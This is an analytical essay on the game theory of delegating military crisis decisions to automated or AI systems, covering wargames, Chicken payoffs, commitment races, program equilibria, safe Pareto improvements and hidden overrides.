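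The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, published an account of the moves in December 2020. After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, the United States used a cyberattack to cut off a Chinese aircraft carrier from the central AI system that advised its commanders. The attack made little difference because the carrier was too old-fashioned to depend on the system. Japan and the United States then held exercises around the Senkaku Islands with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy, while China only watched.

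China then tried to blockade Japan. On its AI's instructions, it sent a single destroyer to close one port. The move baffled the American side, and the blockade failed. China turned to submarines and drones to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and sank an uncrewed cargo ship. When Japan and the United States sent out submarine hunters, China shot down some of the unmanned aircraft among them. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China retaliated with a full missile attack on the allied fleets, which suffered damage and casualties and withdrew out of range. China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese carriers if play had continued.

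Wong said of the first deaths, "It was a different game after that." Until then, both sides had treated unmanned losses as fairly harmless, which made it easier to start shooting.

RAND attributed part of the outcome to how each side divided roles between people and machines. The United States and Japan mostly kept humans in charge of decisions and exposed machines to attack. RAND considered this less escalatory, since people can stop to think and losing machines creates less demand for revenge. China left many decisions to AI while exposing its own sailors. This was more dangerous, but it gave China the initiative, and the more cautious allies spent much of the game reacting. A state that automates alone may therefore gain the initiative even if its rival never backs down.

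Wong and colleagues found that players changed the autonomy settings of their systems to signal resolve, which is close to the commitment move in the benchmark. They also concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. The Sasakawa account attributes escalation more to the Americans' inability to interpret a move chosen by a machine and to the perception that attacking unmanned craft was low-stakes. According to that account, the allies sank the submarine because they had decided that China's behaviour was unacceptable, which sounds more like an ordinary human decision than a runaway exchange between machines.

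One game can show that a sequence of events is possible and draw attention to causes that its designers had missed. It can't show how often the sequence would occur, or whether the same players would have escalated without the machines. Wong views games similarly, and quotes Schelling's remark that nobody, however intelligent, can list the things that never occurred to them. To measure an effect, researchers need to run a game many times and vary one thing, which another article in War on the Rocks calls analytic wargaming. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a step in that direction, a randomised trial using crisis simulations that the Washington think tank ran in early 2023. The players had at least ten years of national security experience and received different information about how far a rival had adopted AI.

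### Equal and unequal rivals

Whether A needs to give up its choice at all depends partly on how much the rival can hurt it. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, start from the standard condition that a state is willing to fight if *pv* − *c* > 0, where *p* is its chance of winning, *v* is the value of the prize and *c* is the cost of war. Autonomous weapons reduce *c*, mainly by keeping soldiers out of danger. The United States carried out 568 drone strikes between 2002 and 2015 without losing a pilot.

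This matters more against a weak opponent, as a hypothetical example separate from the crisis game shows. Suppose the prize is worth 10 and the chance of winning is 60%, so *pv* is 6. If war would bring losses of 8, a threat to fight is a bluff. Autonomous weapons that reduce those losses by 5, to 3, make the threat genuine. If the opponent can also destroy cities, which adds 50 to the losses, the same weapons reduce them only from 58 to 53, and the threat is still a bluff.

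A does not need an automated rule against the weak opponent. If cheap weapons raised A's payoff from a clash in the base game from −10 to 2, A would do better by standing whatever B did, and B would yield even if A's leaders had not committed to standing. The threat is believable because carrying it out would do A little harm. Between equals, a clash would still do A great harm, so the credibility problem that commitment is supposed to solve remains.

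According to Sterbenz and Trager, a strong state can signal its resolve against a weak one by moving inexpensive drones to the border, but its diplomacy may become less convincing. Demands are convincing partly because they expose the state that makes them to some risk, and a very powerful state risks almost nothing. Political scientists call this "Goliath's Curse". The strong state then has to rely more on its reputation for following through, which gives both sides another reason to fight. It may also start making threats over minor issues that were not previously worth a war.

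Sterbenz and Trager expected autonomous weapons to change less between equals. Sending cheap machines towards a nuclear power doesn't prove that a government would accept nuclear war, so they expected states to keep risking their own soldiers to show resolve. They worried that the weapons' speed could make a disabling first strike more attractive, and suggested that a credible deterrent might need systems able to act after the government had been destroyed. But they also thought that machines free of fear and fatigue might prevent some human errors.

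Leys reaches similar conclusions from five invented crises, based on real ones and on weapons already deployed or prototyped. In the case of a weak opponent, a Middle Eastern dictatorship attacks its own people. Its air defences can shoot down crewed American aircraft but not stealthy autonomous ones, so an American president could enforce a "redline" at less risk, and perhaps make other American commitments more believable. In a case between near-equals, an American autonomous aircraft rams a Chinese drone to protect a piloted fighter. Leys expects such incidents to become more common but less dangerous, because no families grieve when a machine is destroyed. He compares the American outcry when Iran detained ten US sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized an American underwater drone that December.

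In another of Leys's scenarios, autonomy weakens commitment. A Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet carrying several politicians, and Moscow blames a malfunction, which nobody can verify. Turkey wants the United States to retaliate, but the possibility of an accident gives Washington an excuse not to. This would help end a crisis, but it also undermines automated threats in general, because a state that can blame its machine has staked less of its reputation. Leys concedes that governments might hold the machine's owner responsible anyway.

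Newer work gives qualified support to the claim that cheaper force makes war more likely. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation completed in 2023, models two major powers in a confrontation over a third country. It identifies three ways autonomous weapons can encourage an attack: by improving the chance of success, lowering the economic cost of fighting or raising its political benefit. Each effect is small and none is certain. In the scenario tested, robotic weapons made no significant difference to Russian public support for an intervention, which is some evidence against the political effect. The dissertation recommends that the United States use the technology to improve its chances of winning and make mobilisation cheaper, because these do more for deterrence than reducing the economic cost of fighting.

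A state facing an equal can also automate its signals and leave the decision to fight to its leaders. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) analyses a government that uses a law or an algorithm to commit itself to costly actions that depend on how resolved it turns out to be. One example is DEFCON, the American alert system, which links each level of threat to set military preparations. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told his colleagues that the Russians would notice at once if the United States lowered its alert. An automatic signal is safer than an automatic attack. But A's leaders can still concede if B ignores the signal, so it helps only to the extent that B takes it as evidence that they won't.

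## When both sides automate

A rival that loses by yielding to a machine can install a machine of its own. No published model seems to apply Fershtman and Judd's theory of delegation directly to this situation. In the nearest recent model, *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, only one side automates, and it automates only its signals. According to a 2026 funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors back research projects, nobody has mapped in detail how delegating decisions to AI could destabilise a crisis. The analysis here therefore combines the delegation stage from the economics of the firm, the payoffs of Chicken, and work on bargainers who bind themselves to incompatible demands.

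### The decision to automate

Suppose each state decides before the crisis whether to automate its response, and then sees what the other has done. If neither automates, they play the base game, and each has an expected payoff of 2.83. If only one automates, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both automate, war follows with probability *q* and gives each state −10; otherwise they settle and get 3 each. Each state's expected payoff when both automate is therefore 3(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 3 − 13*q*. These payoffs and all those below are illustrative, not estimates.

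| | B keeps its choice | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its choice** | 2.83, 2.83 | 1, 4 |
| **A automates** | 4, 1 | 3 − 13*q*, 3 − 13*q* |

The value of *q* depends on what the two machines are instructed to do. If both respond only to an attack, they can go years without either one acting, and *q* is the chance that one misfires or that the two sides disagree about what counts as an attack. If both order troops to hold the same hill, *q* is close to 1.

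Automating always pays against a rival that has kept its choice, because 4 is more than 2.83. Against a rival that has automated, it pays if 3 − 13*q* is more than 1, which means *q* below 2/13. Both states end up better off than without the technology only if 3 − 13*q* is more than 2.83, which means *q* below 1/78. That leaves three cases:

- **Below about 1.3%**, both automate and both gain, though never by more than 0.17.
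- **Between 1.3% and 15.4%**, the states face a prisoner's dilemma like the one between firms that pay output bonuses. Both automate, and both would prefer that neither had. At a *q* of 5%, each expects 2.35, and the risk of war is 5% instead of 0.7%.
- **Above 15.4%**, the game is Chicken again, this time over who automates. Each state wants to be the only one with a machine, and the worst outcome is that both have one.

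If each side loses 100 in a war instead of 10, the two boundaries fall to about 1 in 5,000 and 1.9%. People often assume the middle case without saying so. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, for example, has a defence minister choose between limiting and accelerating autonomous weapons, with payoffs that form a prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used here, the choice would be a prisoner's dilemma only for a fairly narrow range of *q*.

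In the Chicken case there are two lopsided equilibria, in which one state automates and the other gives way, and a symmetric one. Suppose war is certain if both automate (*q* = 1), and each state automates with probability *r*:

- Keeping its choice pays 2.83(1 − *r*) + 1*r*.
- Automating pays 4(1 − *r*) − 10*r*.

The two are equal when *r* is 7/73, or 9.6%. Each state then expects about 2.66, less than the 2.83 it could expect if nobody had invented the machine, even though each installs it less than one time in ten. The risk of war roughly doubles, from 1 in 144 to 1 in 67.

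In this equilibrium, each state automates with probability 7/(78*q* − 5) for any *q* above 15.4%, so making the machines safer by lowering *q* makes states more likely to install them. At a *q* of 50%, each automates about 21% of the time and the overall risk of war is 2.6%. If engineers cut *q* to 20%, each automates 66% of the time and the risk rises to 8.8%. The risk peaks at 15.4% when *q* is also 15.4%, the highest value at which both states always automate. Each then expects a payoff of 1, no better than surrendering the prize. Engineers would have to get *q* below 2.6% to make the risk of war lower than it was at a *q* of 50%.

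### Automating out of fear or out of confidence

Automating adds 1.17 to a state's payoff if the rival has kept its choice, and 2 − 13*q* if the rival has automated. When *q* is below about 6.4%, the second number is larger, so a rival's automation increases a state's gain from automating and the two decisions are strategic complements. Above that threshold they are substitutes.

The difference starts to matter once the system costs something. Suppose *q* is 3% and the system costs 1.4. Automating alone isn't worth that cost, but automating against an automated rival is, because it adds 1.61. There are now two equilibria: neither state automates and each gets 2.83, or both do and each gets 1.21. A government would build the system only out of fear that the other was building one, so an inspection or a convincing promise could keep both from automating. Now suppose *q* is 10% and the cost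 is 1. Automating is then worthwhile only if the rival doesn't automate, so a promise not to automate gives the rival a reason to do so.

Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, derive the same distinction from a model of disputed land. Each player holds part of the territory and can send its military an irrevocable order to occupy more. If both do so, conflict follows. If only one does, the other concedes or fights. When conflict does little harm and moving first gives a large military advantage, the players' actions are complements, and players become aggressive out of fear. When conflict is very harmful, their actions are substitutes, and players become aggressive because they don't fear resistance. Baliga and Sjöström think the Cold War was mostly of the second kind. But they say actions could be complements even when conflict is very harmful, if players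 feared a surprise attack that would lead automatically to conflict. Fast automated strike systems might create that fear.

In the automation game with *q* = 1, where the prize is fixed, raising the cost of war from 10 to 100 cuts the overall risk of war from 1.5% to about 0.02%. Baliga and Sjöström's model also allows the size of the demand to vary, and there a costlier conflict can be more likely, because each player knows that the other would concede more to avoid it and that a challenge would therefore gain more. Governments that could program their machines to claim more land might lose some of the safety that a high cost of war provides.

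Their example of incompatible commitments is the border war between China and India, which involved no automated agents. From 1958, both countries pushed troops into remote, mostly empty territory where they had never jointly marked the border. Neither wanted a war, but neither could withdraw once its forces were in place, and they fought in October and November 1962.

### What bargaining theory predicts

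Economists have formally modeled this kind of collision since Crawford (1982), *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*. In Crawford's model, as Dutta (2011) describes it in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, two bargainers each decide whether to attempt a commitment and how much to demand. If the demands add up to more than there is to share, each bargainer privately learns their own penalty for backing down, then either holds firm or gives in. When the penalty will probably be prohibitive, there are usually equilibria in which they agree. When it probably won't be, disagreement is harder to avoid, and if the probability of a prohibitive penalty is low enough, every equilibrium includes a chance of disagreement.

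As in the automation game, more people make a commitment when they can probably escape it, because the risk is lower. In Dutta's simplified version, if each side has a 40% chance of finding itself unable to back down, there is an equilibrium in which each demands 70% of the total. In that equilibrium, neither side can back down 16% of the time, and both get nothing.

Ellingsen and Miettinen (2007), in *Disagreement and Authority*, reach the bleaker conclusion that when both negotiators can bind themselves irrevocably at a small cost, the only symmetric equilibrium has a high probability of disagreement. In the other equilibria, one side takes everything. Their 2008 paper allows for failed attempts to commit. According to Baliga and Sjöström's summary, both sides then always attempt the most extreme commitment. If each side's attempt succeeds 90% of the time, both succeed and the talks collapse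 81% of the time.

These bargainers nearly always commit, while the states above do so only 9.6% of the time, because yielding has different consequences in the two games. A negotiator who stays flexible against someone demanding everything gets roughly nothing, which is also the payoff from disagreement, so they lose little by committing too. In the crisis game, a state that yields gets 1 and war gives −10, so committing too can be far worse than yielding. We should therefore worry most about near-universal commitment in crises where leaders see yielding as almost as bad as fighting, perhaps because they expect to lose power either way.

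Dutta objects to the way commitments fail in the 2008 paper. The device sometimes forces a bargainer to back down whatever the other side does, whereas a person free to choose would stand firm after seeing the other give in. If the cost of backing down can instead take any value in a range, and both sides face the same cost and learn it almost exactly, disagreement disappears. A greedy demand gives the opponent less reason to concede, so modest demands make better commitments. In a later paper, *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta finds that bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately.

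These more hopeful results assume people who can still back down if they accept a loss, so they fit a president who has staked a reputation better than they fit a machine with no override, which can't back down at all. The value of past agreements may still carry over to machines. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025) finds that players who meet once never commit to anything less than the whole prize. If they meet repeatedly, and each agreement becomes the default for the next round, patient players can get close to the best joint result. Two states with a long-settled boundary have this kind of default, unlike two states disputing a newly built island.

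Real people also clash less than the theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs of people divide €12. If they failed to agree, the proposer got €2 and the responder got nothing. When only the responder could commit, responders asked for about half, although self-interest implied a demand for €10. When both could commit, both tended to commit to the even split, and in the later rounds pairs lost almost no money to failed deals. These results are encouraging, but the players had an obvious even split and several rounds against different partners to learn from, which governments disputing an island lack.

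### The race to commit first

When *q* is above 15.4%, the state that automates first wins, because the second state does best to keep its own choice rather than automate. Below 15.4%, the first state's advantage lasts only until the second automates too.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, made a general argument of this sort about AI systems that judge actions purely by their consequences. Such agents have an incentive to commit as early as possible, so they may do it before they have thought properly about what they are committing to. Kokotajlo offered this as a strong claim weakly held. The payoffs here suggest how much carelessness a race could justify. Suppose a state could get in first with a hurried system that has a chance *e* of starting a war by itself. Using the system is worth 4 − 14*e*. A state that expects no race would otherwise expect 2.83, so it accepts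 the system if *e* is below 8%. A state that expects its rival to get in first would otherwise expect 1, so it accepts the system if *e* is below 21%.

*Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) describes how a race to commit turns a contest of many moves into one settled in the commitment phase. Afterwards the players can only watch, and diplomats lose the later moves in which they might have found a way out.

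When both states may install an automated system, war comes from the delay between installing one and convincing the other side that it exists. The states are then like Schelling's two bargainers whose letters cross in the post. If the slower state always saw the faster one's system in time, the race would be unfair but peaceful. A government might even lengthen the delay on purpose. In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, an agent can block information about the other's commitments, to show that the other can't influence it by committing early. The risk is that the other agent does the same. A less dangerous option in that model is to make a partial commitment early and settle the details after learning more.

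DiGiovanni also avoids assuming that the agents will reach an equilibrium. The same caution applies to the 9.6% figure, which holds only if each government judges the other's intentions correctly. If each thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will automate, both automate, and with *q* = 1 they go to war.

### Rules that depend on the rival's rule

So far, neither machine's choice has depended on the other's instructions. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz proposed program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) gives the standard example for the prisoner's dilemma, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. The crisis version is the matching rule already described, which yields to a copy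 of itself and stands firm against everything else. The next table compares it with the alternatives, assuming that war is certain whenever both sides stand firm by rule.

| | B keeps its choice | B always stands | B matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its choice** | 2.83, 2.83 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| **A always stands** | 4, 1 | −10, −10 | −10, −10 |
| **A matches** | 4, 1 | −10, −10 | 3, 3 |

Matching is never worse than always standing, and it is 13 points better against a rival that also matches. If both governments see this and rule out always standing, each does better by matching than by keeping its own choice, whatever the other then does, so both install matching.

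Under the rule, the state goes to war every time against a rival that always stands, which is harsher than necessary. One reply in discussions of commitment races is to resist an unfair demand only often enough to make it unprofitable. Here that means going to war slightly more than one time in 14, which brings the rival's payoff from always standing just below 3. The state still has to bind itself to do this, because once it faces such a rival, it expects only about 0.2 from following the rule and could get 1 by yielding.

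Conditional rules work only if each side can read the other's rule. Suppose both states use matching rules, but inspection fails to detect the match with probability *q*. Each state's expected payoff is then 3 − 13*q*, the same formula as at the start of this section, with *q* now the failure rate of an inspection. The states do better than the no-machine benchmark only if inspection fails in fewer than one in 78 crises.

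Checking for identical code is likely to fail, because two programs that behave the same way would fight if their code differed by one character. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call equilibria that rely on this check very brittle. They instead study programs that run the opponent's program, and so treat two programs alike if they act alike. A military using this approach would have to give the enemy a working copy of its response software, on which the enemy could practise until it found an attack that triggered no response.

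Inspection may also reveal information that a rival could exploit. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example in which one country can't tell whether its neighbour's army is strong. Inspectors could find out, but they would also discover the army's weak point, so the neighbour keeps them out. If the first country thinks a strong army unlikely enough, it offers less than a strong neighbour would accept, and a strong neighbour fights. Their solution is a device that reveals the secret only to a rival whose own device rules out exploiting it. Readable rules can also make aggressive commitments more attractive because, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out, a commitment is more believable when others can verify it.

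The two designs also have to be compatible. Two shops that each promise to undercut the other, for example, cannot both keep their promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid such contradictions by requiring every device to specify an action against every possible opposing device. Two rival militaries would therefore have to agree on a list of possible devices before either wrote any code.

The two sides may also disagree about which bargain to automate. By Kalai and colleagues' folk theorem, conditional devices could support payoffs of 3 each, or 4 for A and 1 for B. They could also support a mixture, because the devices can award the prize by a lottery that neither side can rig. A would prefer a rule that recognises only rivals who accept the 4–1 division, and B would prefer one that requires an equal split. Choosing a rule is therefore also a game of Chicken, because if each side installs the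 one it prefers, neither rule recognises the other and both sides get −10.

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) see this as a general limit on folk theorems. To know whether a deal is an improvement, the players need a view on what would happen without it. In Chicken, each player may expect to win, or may pretend to, and then no deal looks good to both.

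### Agreeing on less without agreeing on who wins

Safe Pareto improvements are meant to avoid that argument. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) imagine principals who hand a game to representatives and trust them to play it well. The principals jointly change the instructions so that, however the representatives would have played under the original ones, no principal ends up worse off and sometimes one or more end up better off. They can do this without predicting who would have won.

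Sauerberg and Oesterheld build such improvements by having the players play a symbolic copy of the game and then act on the result. In one of their examples, Chicken has payoffs of −9 each for a clash, 5 and 1 if one side swerves, and 3 each if both do. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and itself nothing. It would never choose this on its own, but conceding produces the highest total payoff, which the players can share through side payments. In the copy, the payoffs are −2 each for a clash, 5 and 3 if one side swerves, and 4 each if both do. Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same incentives and should play the same way.

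The base crisis game has no spare value of this kind. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that if two different results of a two-player game are already Pareto optimal, no improvement of this type exists, even if players can throw value away. In the base game, the three results other than war are all Pareto optimal. Side payments don't help either. The 3 that each state gets when both yield can't rise for both, and any rescaling that keeps the 3 fixed but changes other payoffs must lower either the 4 or the 1.

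An improvement therefore needs a new outcome from outside the game, and the natural candidate is a less harmful way to clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) suggests a way to add one, called renegotiation. Each program keeps its own default, however aggressive, but if both programs have a renegotiation clause and their defaults would collide, they switch to an outcome that is better for both. Suppose two states agree that if both machines stand, they will fire into an empty stretch of sea and hand the dispute to a mediator, which gives each state 0 instead of −10. Each machine also has instructions to score this outcome as −10, so that it takes no more risks than before. Each state's expected payoff from mutual automation is now 3 − 3*q*. At a *q* of 5%, that is 2.85, up from 2.35.

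The guarantee applies only once both states have the machines. When the governments decide whether to install them, they still know that a clash would do less harm than before. At a *q* of 50%, the danger of real war had limited each state to automating about 21% of the time, with an expected payoff of 2.46. With the mock clash, a state facing an automated rival gets 1.5 by automating and 1 by keeping its choice, so both states always automate and get 1.5. This removes the risk of a war between the machines but leaves both states worse off by their own reckoning, because half their crises now end in a clash that neither wins.

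The states would also have to trust each other to stop after the mock clash. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) relies on commitments that the other side can check afterwards, such as disarming, so neither has to reveal its software beforehand. Checking such commitments is closer to what arms inspectors already do than reading an enemy's code, but the penalty for breaking them still has to be large enough to make a government comply.

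## Whether the rival can see the automation

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union has built a machine that will wipe out life on Earth if anyone drops a nuclear bomb on the country. A rogue American general sends his bombers before the Soviets have announced the machine. Strangelove, an adviser to the American president, objects that a doomsday machine is pointless if its owner keeps it secret. People often repeat the line as a rule about automated threats, and it agrees with Schelling's view that the other side has to see a commitment for it to work. The real Soviet Union, however, kept Perimeter secret.

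The rule holds for a machine the rival doesn't suspect, which can start a war but can't deter one. But the rival needn't be sure the machine exists to be deterred. In the two-move deterrence game, a 1 in 14 chance (about 7%) is enough to make the challenger hold back. The payoffs behind that figure, and all those below, are illustrative, not estimates. A government might get all the deterrence it wants from a rumour, but then it has no reason to build the machine, and the rival can work that out too.

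### When intelligence is slightly unreliable

Models of commitment usually assume that one player moves first and that the other sees the move perfectly. In *Commitment and Observability in Games*, Bagwell (1995) dropped the second assumption and found that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the first mover's advantage.

The reasoning also applies to the deterrence game if the machine costs something. Suppose it costs the defender 0.1, and the challenger's intelligence service is right 99% of the time about whether the defender has one. If the service were never wrong, the defender would buy the machine, the challenger would hold back, and the defender would get 2.9 instead of 1.

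Now suppose the service is wrong 1% of the time and everyone expects the defender to buy. A challenger that receives a report of no machine concludes that the report is mistaken and holds back anyway. The defender can then save 0.1 by not buying, so buying for certain can't be part of an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium without randomness, the defender has no machine and the challenger advances regardless of the report, because it concludes that any report of a machine is mistaken. The defender gets 1, the same payoff as if no machine were available.

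Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) pointed out in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that Bagwell's claim depends on excluding mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with set probabilities. They showed that Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the full-commitment outcome when the noise is small. The deterrence game also has such an equilibrium, in which the challenger always holds back after a report of a machine and occasionally advances after a report of none. These advances give the defender just enough reason to pay for the machine most of the time.

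| Reports that are wrong | Defender buys the machine | Challenger advances after a report of none | Defender's expected payoff | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88% | 5% | 2.89 | 1 in 2,100 |
| 5% | 59% | 8% | 2.85 | 1 in 420 |
| 10% | 41% | 20% | 2.64 | 1 in 120 |

When 1% of intelligence reports are wrong, the defender keeps nearly all of the 2.9 payoff it would get with perfect intelligence. The risk of war grows much faster than the defender's payoff falls, because war happens when the intelligence service fails to detect a machine and the challenger then advances. Once more than about 12.7% of reports are wrong, the machine is never worth buying. If the defender's loss from war were 100 instead of 10, that limit would fall to 1.8%.

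The same game has a third equilibrium, in which the defender almost never buys, so the mathematics alone doesn't determine which equilibrium two governments would reach. Van Damme and Hurkens favour the one near full commitment and offer a theory of why rational players would select it. In models where players learn by trial and error, they often settle on the outcome with no first-mover advantage instead.

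Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, ran an experiment on the dispute with students in Berlin, using a market game with the same structure as Bagwell's. In the noisy versions, the first mover wrote a choice on a sticker inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips, which determined whether the signal on the outside would be true. Each version had 20 pairs of players, who changed partners for each of the five rounds.

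When signals were always true, 15 of the 20 first movers committed in the first round and 14 in the last. Huck and Müller thought some had become bored. When 1% of signals were false, the number who committed rose from 13 to 19, and when 10% were false, from 7 to 14. Huck and Müller concluded that experienced players behave more as van Damme and Hurkens predict than as Bagwell predicts. But governments don't get four practice crises with full feedback, so the first round is probably the better guide. In that round, about two thirds of the first movers gave up their advantage when 10% of signals were false.

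Gathering intelligence also costs money. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the second player has to pay even a small amount to observe the first player's action, equilibrium payoffs in many standard games are the same as if it couldn't observe the action. If a challenger is sure the defender has a machine, it won't pay to check, and a defender that knows this won't pay for the machine. The paper also finds that commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational, which is consistent with how the students in Berlin behaved.

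Noise does less damage in the base crisis game. If A expects B to yield, A wants to stand whether or not B can see what A has done, so A standing and B yielding remains an equilibrium however bad B's intelligence is. But there is also an equilibrium in which A yields and B stands, dismissing every report of A's commitment as a mistake. A's machine settles who yields when observation is perfect, but when observation is noisy it does so only if B believes the reports.

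### Hidden instructions

A rival may know that a government has handed over a decision without knowing the instructions. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that a contract outsiders can't see doesn't work as a commitment, in terms of Nash equilibrium outcomes, if everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems between principal and agent and that the two have the same preferences over income and effort. Secrecy would help the owners of the two firms that paid output bonuses. Neither would gain from a bonus that its rival couldn't react to, so both would drop it and earn 400 each instead of 288.

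Katz also found an important exception. Contract terms that a principal writes purely to manage the agent can commit the agent as a side effect. Governments have comparable internal reasons to automate. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests that autocrats who distrust their own soldiers may want fewer people between themselves and a nuclear launch. Automation may also tempt states that doubt their nuclear forces would survive a first strike. Conventional war, the subject of Horowitz's 2019 article *When Speed Kills*, may move so fast that a government fears losing before it can make a considered decision, and so delegates in advance. A rival that understands these fears can suspect that a government has automated, even if it has never seen the system.

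Katz's result doesn't determine which of the deterrence game's two Nash outcomes hidden delegation will produce. In one of them, the challenger holds back because the defender plans to fight. That outcome isn't subgame-perfect, but Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, prove that hidden delegation can support outcomes of this kind in a large class of games where players move in turn. A machine with orders to fight would carry them out, so a challenger that expects such orders can be right to hold back. Secrecy therefore weakens a deterrent commitment but doesn't make it worthless.

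Their main example is a bargain over $6. A proposer offers the responder either $1 or $5, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. A responder acting alone would accept $1. Suppose the responder instead hires an agent on a hidden contract that pays only for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one. The proposer sees the agent but not the contract, and makes the high offer if it is at least 80% sure that the contract has these terms. In the deterrence game the threshold is only 1 in 14, or about 7%, because a war would hurt the challenger far more than a refusal hurts the proposer.

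The bargaining game has another equilibrium, in which the responder doesn't hire anyone because the proposer would assume that any agent had a weak contract. Koçkesen and Ok find that assumption unreasonable. Hiring costs money, and a responder with a weak agent would end up worse off than one with no agent, so the agent's presence is evidence of tough instructions. They build this reasoning into a stricter test for equilibria. Under this test, a player always delegates if delegation is cheap enough and some Nash outcome, with the rival still responding rationally throughout, would give the player a higher payoff than deciding for itself. A challenger could reason similarly about a government that installs an expensive response system, since leaders who intend to concede don't need to buy one.

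For this to work in the deterrence game, three things have to be true:

- The challenger must be able to see that the leaders no longer make the decision, even if it can't see the instructions.
- The machine must cost less than 2, which is what the defender gains when the challenger holds back.
- Nobody may change the instructions once the challenger has moved.

The rival can also infer less about toughness from the system's cost if the government had other reasons to buy it. Militaries buy automation to save staff and process information faster, so an expensive new command system may still be programmed to respond cautiously. The internal reasons in Katz's exception help a hidden threat only when they require the machine to respond forcefully.

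Experiments haven't settled whether people draw this inference. Koçkesen and Ok describe a bargaining experiment by Fershtman and Gneezy, published in 2001, whose results didn't fit any of the theories well. The players who delegated had to do so, so their opponents could learn nothing from the delegation.

Koçkesen (2007), in *Unobservable contracts as precommitments*, shows that when both players can sign hidden contracts, these contracts can support any Nash outcome that gives each player more than it could guarantee itself. Some of these outcomes leave both players better off than if they had decided for themselves, so secret delegation can support cooperation as well as threats.

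### A hidden override

An established firm can try to keep a newcomer out of its market by signing a contract in which it promises to pay a third party extra if it lets the newcomer in without a fight. Gerratana and Koçkesen, in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information*, show that such a contract can work even if the newcomer can't read it. It fails if the firm and the third party can renegotiate freely, because the newcomer knows that once it enters, they will cancel the contract and share the money a fight would have wasted.

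An override that the rival can't see is like a contract that one side can rewrite in secret. Using it is even easier than renegotiating, because the leaders don't need anyone else's consent. After an advance, their payoff is 1 if they stop the machine and −10 if they let it fight.

With these payoffs, a challenger that knows the machine exists should advance only if it is more than 93% sure that the leaders can and will stop the machine. It may well be that sure, because nearly every government would want an override, if only for safety, and the challenger knows this. Deterrence then depends on whatever might prevent the leaders from using the override, such as a broken communications link or a response too fast for them to interrupt.

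Economists have found that some obstacles to renegotiation preserve part of a commitment. In one bargaining example in Gerratana and Koçkesen (2009), *Strategic Effects of Incomplete and Renegotiation-Proof Contracts*, the third party can't see what the rival has done. When the rival defies the threat, the player who made it wants to change the contract. But the third party assumes that the rival complied and that the old contract will therefore pay in full, so it rejects any lower offer. The contract survives because the player can't prove that the situation has changed. Norway's 1949 directive relied on a similar obstacle when it required officers to treat any order to stop as false.

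This protection isn't general. In Gerratana and Koçkesen's second example, two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes, and the same kind of contract fails. Private information can also hinder renegotiation. They describe a 1988 model by Dewatripont in which a firm's contract with its labour union may still deter a newcomer, because the firm learns something before the renegotiation that the union doesn't know. In their own market-entry example, however, a contract to fight in every circumstance doesn't survive renegotiation, because a firm that finds it would gain a great deal by giving in has to give in.

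*Competing Vertical Structures* (Caillaud, Jullien and Picard, 1995) has the closest model to a government that announces an automated response but keeps a secret way to cancel it. In the model, two principals publicly announce contracts with their agents and can then secretly renegotiate them. The announcements can still act as commitments, depending on whether the agents' actions are strategic complements and on how each agent's action directly affects the other principal. This result depends on renegotiation being possible. But the agents in the model have private information and don't respond to each other's moves, whereas a leadership with an override can wait to see what its rival does. The model therefore gives a government little reason to think that its announcement will act as a commitment.

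Software might remove the opportunity to renegotiate. In *Mediated Renegotiation*, Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2025) design contracts that prevent renegotiation by creating extra private information. Smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a public blockchain, can carry them out without a trusted third party. This works well for a contract that only moves money. A weapon also needs power, fuel and a working launcher, and a government that owns these can disable them whatever the blockchain records.

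### Proving what software will do

Horowitz notes that the level of autonomy in a weapon system isn't directly observable. Depending on a software setting, the same ship can wait for an officer to approve each shot or fire on its own. Players in RAND's wargame changed such settings to signal resolve, but a real opponent photographing the ship would see no difference. The opponent would have to rely on the word of the ship's government, which is weak evidence because a government that has left its officers in charge gains just as much by claiming that the ship will fire on its own.

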